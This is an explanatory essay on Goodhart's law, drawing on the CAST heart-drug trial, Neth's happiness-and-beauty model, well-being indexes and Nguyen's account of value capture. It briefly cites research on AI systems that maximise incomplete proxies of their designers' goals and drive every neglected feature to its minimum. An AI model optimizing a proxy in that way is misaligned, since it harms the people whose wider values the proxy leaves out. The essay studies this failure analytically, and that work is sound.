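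Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. Suppose researchers find that people who walk 8,000 steps a day are healthier than people who walk 3,000. That doesn't mean 40,000 steps would be better still. The researchers may have fitted a straight line to part of a curve, or there may be a distance beyond which walking starts to damage the knees. *Embedded Agency* treats this failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because the relationship can change sharply with little warning. Studying more people who walk between 3,000 and 8,000 steps might never reveal that it breaks down at higher counts.

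### The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

Causal failure happens when someone changes the measure without changing the good in the same way. A teacher who secretly raises her pupils' marks, for example, doesn't teach them anything by doing so. This failure can be much harder to see in medicine.

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, in which its main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* quotes Howick's explanation that these beats can develop into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is often fatal. Doctors could count the extra beats with a portable monitor and reduce them with drugs. It was reasonable to hope that patients with fewer extra beats would live longer.

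The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, set out to test this in 1987. Researchers enrolled 1,498 patients who had had a heart attack within the previous two years and had at least six extra beats an hour. They assigned 755 patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 on the placebo:

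drugs: 63 / 755 = 8.3%

placebo: 26 / 743 = 3.5%.

At the placebo rate, about 26 of the patients on the drugs would have died, so the drugs seem to have caused about 37 deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the risk of death from an abnormal heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, was 3.6 times higher on the drugs. The 95% confidence interval is 1.7 to 7.9, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but there is little doubt that the drugs did harm. The researchers stopped giving both drugs early. They later tested a third drug, ethmozine, but ended that trial in 1992 because it also increased deaths. As *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* points out, the drugs had suppressed the extra beats.

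Counting the beats more accurately would not have saved anyone, because the drugs changed the count without making the patients' hearts safer. The researchers discovered this only because they also counted deaths. But CAST doesn't show that flecainide is dangerous for everyone. The review that gives the 3.6 figure criticizes doctors for extending the result to kinds of heart disease that the trial didn't include. Those doctors may be making a mistake similar to the one behind extremal failure, assuming that a relationship found in one group holds in another.

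### People who respond to being measured

Adversarial failure happens because other people have goals of their own. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more. She announces that part of their grade will depend on how many questions they ask. Students with nothing to ask will now ask something anyway, which wastes class time, and the number of questions is no longer a good sign of interest.

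Manheim and Garrabrant call this sort of result a cobra effect. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

A harmless measure can also become harmful when more comes to depend on the result. British schools introduced a short phonics check to find young children likely to have trouble reading. Manheim reports that it soon became a way of judging teachers and schools, which gave them a reason to care about the result for its own sake.

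### Maximising happiness and neglecting beauty

Even a perfectly accurate measure can lead people astray if it covers only one of the goods they care about. The philosopher Sven Neth shows how this can happen in a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, describes a world where only happiness, x, and beauty, y, matter. They count equally, so the true value of a state is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and there are limited resources to spend on them:

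2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of happiness or beauty takes twice as many resources as the one before, so dividing them equally is best. Then 2^x and 2^y are both 10, x and y are both about 3.32, and the state is worth 6.64.

Suppose a government can't easily measure beauty, so it maximises happiness alone. It starts with 3 units of each.

| Happiness | Beauty | Resources used | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
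| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

At first the government does some good by using idle resources. After that, it can increase happiness only by giving up beauty, and each unit of beauty it gives up adds less happiness than the one before. The last unit adds only 0.08 units of happiness. The government ends at (4.25, 0), with 1.75 fewer units of value than it started with.

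A government that started at (2, 2), which has a value of 4, would end at the same place but gain 0.25. It would have gained 2 by stopping at (4, 2). Both governments finish about 2.4 units below the best possible state, a gap that Neth calls the ideal proxy loss. Learning how to maximise the true value would leave them better off if it used up less value than that.

### When neglecting a good makes things worse

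Neth takes his model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), where Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built it to study AI systems that pursue an incomplete version of what their designers want. They first prove that if maximising a proxy leads to a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest possible value there. This is because, if any beauty were left, the government could give up a little of it and spend the resources on happiness, so it would not yet have maximised happiness.

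Maximising a measure that leaves out something valuable isn't always bad. Suppose there are 5 units of resources, and each unit of happiness or beauty takes one unit of resources to produce. A unit of happiness is worth 1 and a unit of beauty is worth 2. Someone who maximises beauty alone will end up with 5 units of beauty and no happiness. That state is worth 10, which is the most those resources can achieve.

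Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls Compactness to identify when maximising a proxy is harmful. Roughly, the condition is that nobody can keep raising or lowering any feature forever without either running out of resources or bringing the true value below a given level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when maximising any incomplete proxy would push the true value below any level we choose, provided that some neglected feature could fall far enough. For example, if beauty could fall to −100, the government would end with about 4.32 units of happiness and a true value of about −95.7.

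Neth has two objections to this condition. One is that we can infer from it only what would happen if a neglected feature could fall far enough, and perhaps it can't. The government that started at (2, 2) came out ahead because beauty could not fall below zero. If beauty could have fallen to −1, that government would have ended with a true value of 3.29, less than the 4 it began with.

His other objection is that Compactness rules out any limit on how bad things can get. Suppose we convert every true value to a number between 0 and 1, keeping the states in the same order. Beauty could then fall forever without bringing the value below 0, so Compactness fails. But a government that maximises happiness starting from (3, 3) still ends up in a worse state.

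Neth proposes two conditions to replace it:

- Minimal Balance: in every affordable state with the highest true value, some neglected feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some neglected feature is above its minimum now, and every affordable state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present state.

If Minimal Balance holds, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best state. If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing would. The happiness-and-beauty world satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, but Actual Balance only from (3, 3).

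Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Once we grant that a world without beauty would be worse than the present one, the theorem adds only that maximising happiness leads to a world without beauty. But it's often easy to tell whether Actual Balance holds. Neth's example is an academic department that maximises the number of papers it publishes. It might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers to publish many more, but no number of insignificant papers would make its research better than it is now.

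The bigger limitation is that these results concern the long run and assume that whoever maximises the proxy controls everything else. A woman who adds a morning walk to her day won't give up everything else in her life to take more steps. The model gives us much more reason to worry about pursuing a proxy without limit than about using one in moderation.

### Well-being scores as targets for governments

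A proxy can also include every good but weight some of them wrongly. The economists Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues warn in *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law* that this may happen if governments try to maximise answers to a single question about happiness or life satisfaction. They favour collecting such answers. Their warning comes from a passage they left out of a published reply to economists who want well-being to be the goal of government.

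The economists' evidence is that people are more likely to choose an option with a higher income than to expect it to make them happier or more satisfied. This suggests that the survey questions give income less weight than people themselves do. The economists think traditional statistics such as national income give it too much weight.

Misweighting may do little harm until the score becomes a target. Suppose people care equally about their own comfort and their children's education, but their satisfaction scores give comfort a weight of 0.8 and education a weight of 0.2. A government moves money out of schools, which raises comfort by 3 points and lowers education by 4:

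change in satisfaction score = (0.8 × 3) − (0.2 × 4) = +1.6

change by people's own weights = (0.5 × 3) − (0.5 × 4) = −0.5.

If comfort and education used to rise and fall together, the satisfaction score would have seemed an excellent guide to both. It can still fail as a target, even if nobody cheats. A well-meaning government with a limited budget will look for the cheapest way to raise the score, so it will tend to favor whatever the score overweights. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that it might spend too little on education, foreign aid or basic income support. They write that to guarantee the target can't backfire, we would have to be sure that the score could never rise while overall well-being fell.

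Perhaps no measure of well-being could meet that standard, so failing it isn't enough reason to reject one. The evidence about income also depends on the assumption that people's choices reveal the right weights. A man who takes a better-paid job he expects to dislike may be overvaluing money, in which case the survey question is a better guide than his choice. But a government can see the risk of relying on one number without knowing who is right. If it publishes several, voters can at least notice when one rises at the expense of another.

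### When the measure changes what people want

The patients in CAST still wanted to live, so they had every reason to object to a treatment that improved only their heartbeat counts. People sometimes lose their reason to object because a measure changes what they want. Nguyen calls this value capture and gives three conditions for it:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
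2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit version of some value, which is typically simplified, standardised or expressed as a number.
3. That version, without any adjustment, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

A relative of Nguyen's went on a long European holiday with her old friends John and Shelley, who both wore step counters. The two refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily goals. Their counters may have been accurate. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clearer to them than the value of an evening with a friend.

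His other main case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened after *US News and World Report* began ranking American law schools. Applicants used to choose between schools with different missions, such as legal research, corporate law or helping poor communities. This made many of them think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once there was a ranking, most tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Many schools also gave up their distinctive missions to improve the few numbers that mattered most to the ranking, such as the test scores of new students.

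Nguyen distinguishes the schools from the applicants. A school that fell in the ranking soon lost donations and interest from students, so its administrators may have changed their behaviour without changing their values. Some applicants also had a practical reason to care about the ranking, because employers did. Espeland and Sauder nevertheless concluded that most applicants cared about the ranking itself. This is hard to establish from what applicants write online, since someone who wants a high-ranked school only to get a job may write about it in much the same way.

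Value capture can be hard to notice even in oneself. A scholar may sincerely say that she values truth and wisdom but judge each of her articles by its citation count. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the metric changes how she applies her values without changing the values she states.

People get most of their values from parents, friends and culture, so value capture can't be wrong merely because it gives them a value from outside. It can also be voluntary, since many people buy a step counter to motivate themselves. Nguyen's objection is that values work better when people can adjust them to their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and came home from his trips rested and happy. He had used boredom and enjoyment as evidence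 about which goals suited him, an idea he takes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram.

Institutions can't let everyone adjust their metrics in this way. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only someone with local knowledge could measure it. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant official who has to add up the land in a whole country, but it doesn't measure how many people the land can feed. Nguyen thinks institutional metrics are generally more like acres, which makes them useful to institutions but poor personal values.

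Nguyen develops these ideas in his 2026 book *The Score*. A 99% Invisible podcast episode about the book, also titled *The Score*, recounts how he nearly left philosophy because he had come to care about journal rankings and was bored by his own work. It also describes how he catches himself worrying about his son's screen time, although his own rose sharply in a week when he read two translations of Kant on a tablet. In the book, Nguyen asks why scores can be so enjoyable in games and so deadening at work. Part of his answer is that a player who dislikes a game's definition of success can stop playing, whereas an employee who ignores her targets may lose her job.

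### Why proxies are often worth using

Nguyen largely agrees with the objection that his worries apply only to people who use proxies badly. He doesn't count his own step goal as value capture, because he still puts his richer idea of health first. He also accepts that value capture is sometimes worth its drawbacks.

The alternative to a proxy is often someone's general impression, which can be worse. For example, people who judge a painful procedure from memory tend to neglect how long it lasted. Numbers can also expose things that powerful people would prefer to hide. Nguyen describes how the New York police began counting arrests and solved cases, which at first helped reveal corruption and bias. Officers then learned to discourage people from reporting crimes, and to write speeding tickets because each one opens and closes a case at once. He admits he learned this from a television drama,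 so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

Shared targets are most useful when many people have to act together and can all count the same thing. Everyone counts deaths in the same way, but people don't agree on how to measure mental health. Nguyen thinks the benefits of precise common targets outweigh the drawbacks for vaccination and carbon emissions, but probably not for fitness or music. He recommends using large-scale targets only for large-scale projects, so that they don't take over the rest of life.

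### Whether there is a true value to miss

A proxy can fail only if there is a true value for it to differ from. Neth's model contains an exact true value for every state of the world, but real people don't seem to have anything like that. The weights they give to different goods are vague, their answers depend on how a question is worded, and nobody has found a list of numerical values in a human brain. If people have no true values, Goodhart's law may rest on a confusion.

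The law needs much less than an exact true value. Neth points out that Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others, not on how much better they are, and some pairs of states may not be comparable at all. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. We can check this in the happiness-and-beauty world by giving happiness a weight of w and beauty a weight of 1 − w. Going from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) gains 1.25 units of happiness and loses 3 units of beauty, so it makes things worse whenever

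1.25w < 3(1 − w),

which is true if w is below about 0.7. A woman who can't decide whether happiness should get 0.4 or 0.6 can still be certain that the change is bad.

The law also doesn't require goods to be independent of what anyone wants. The patients in CAST didn't get what they wanted from the drugs, and even an error theorist like Mackie could agree with that.

The doubt is more serious when people have no shared goal. Manheim uses the example of education, which is supposed to produce satisfied adults, capable workers, curious minds and informed citizens. If the people who set the exams can't agree on how to balance these aims, education has no single goal that exam results could fail to measure. The results can still fail to measure what each person wanted, so a bad measure is still bad, even though the disagreement makes a good one harder to choose.

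Value capture raises a different problem. If John used to care about opera and now cares only about steps, his holiday was a failure by his old values but a success by his new ones. We can't use Goodhart's law to decide which values to judge it by. Nguyen would ask whether John's life has become more absorbing or more tedious, but someone could reject that standard too. An objective list theorist who includes friendship can say that John has lost something. A desire theorist would find this harder to say if John, even after careful thought, no longer wants those evenings with his friends.

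### Precautions and the signs that they are needed

Manheim recommends putting more effort into a measure when more depends on it. The precautions below, most of which he discusses, all have drawbacks, so it helps to know when each is worth taking.

| Sign | Precaution | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Top scorers usually do worse on a second test | Test people more than once and move high scores towards the average | Takes time, and doesn't remove an error that affects every test |
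| The target is far beyond anything researchers have studied | Aim for a sufficient score instead of the highest possible one | People may treat a limit as a target |
| The measure has improved, but nobody has checked the good itself | Compare what happens to people with and without the treatment | Slow and expensive |
| People can raise their scores without doing anything useful | Imagine how someone could game the measure before introducing it, or keep part of it secret | Secrecy can seem unfair, and people eventually work out the secret |
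| Time and money are moving away from whatever the measure leaves out | Add a measure of what is missing, even a crude one | Gives people another number to game |
| The people in charge disagree about what the measure is for | Agree on a compromise first, or don't measure at all | Takes long discussions and may leave people without clear feedback |

Some of these drawbacks have occurred in practice. After regulators limited airline crews' working hours, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the limit as they could, and some crews may now work more than before. Adding measures helps only if they have different weaknesses. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, art doesn't affect the score, so recording the hours spent on art could protect it. But testing more subjects wouldn't help if the students were cheating on all the tests.

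Neth suggests a simpler rule that he calls chill optimization. We choose the best proxy we can find, pursue it until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires far less information than a method from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which we keep changing the proxy to reflect how much each feature currently matters. To use their method, we would have to measure the things we adopted a proxy to avoid measuring.

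But we can't always tell when things are getting worse. The harm may take years to appear or have several possible causes. A doctor who prescribed flecainide in 1988 would have seen a few patients die, but a few would also have died on a placebo. Researchers noticed the difference only by comparing hundreds of patients in each group. When harm is hard to see in individual cases, someone has to run a comparison like this before many people rely on the proxy.

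Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a step counter for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten about both. A woman with a step counter could use a simple check: write down what she wants from walking before she starts, and reread it after three months. If a walk feels wasted because she left the counter at home, she should reread it sooner.
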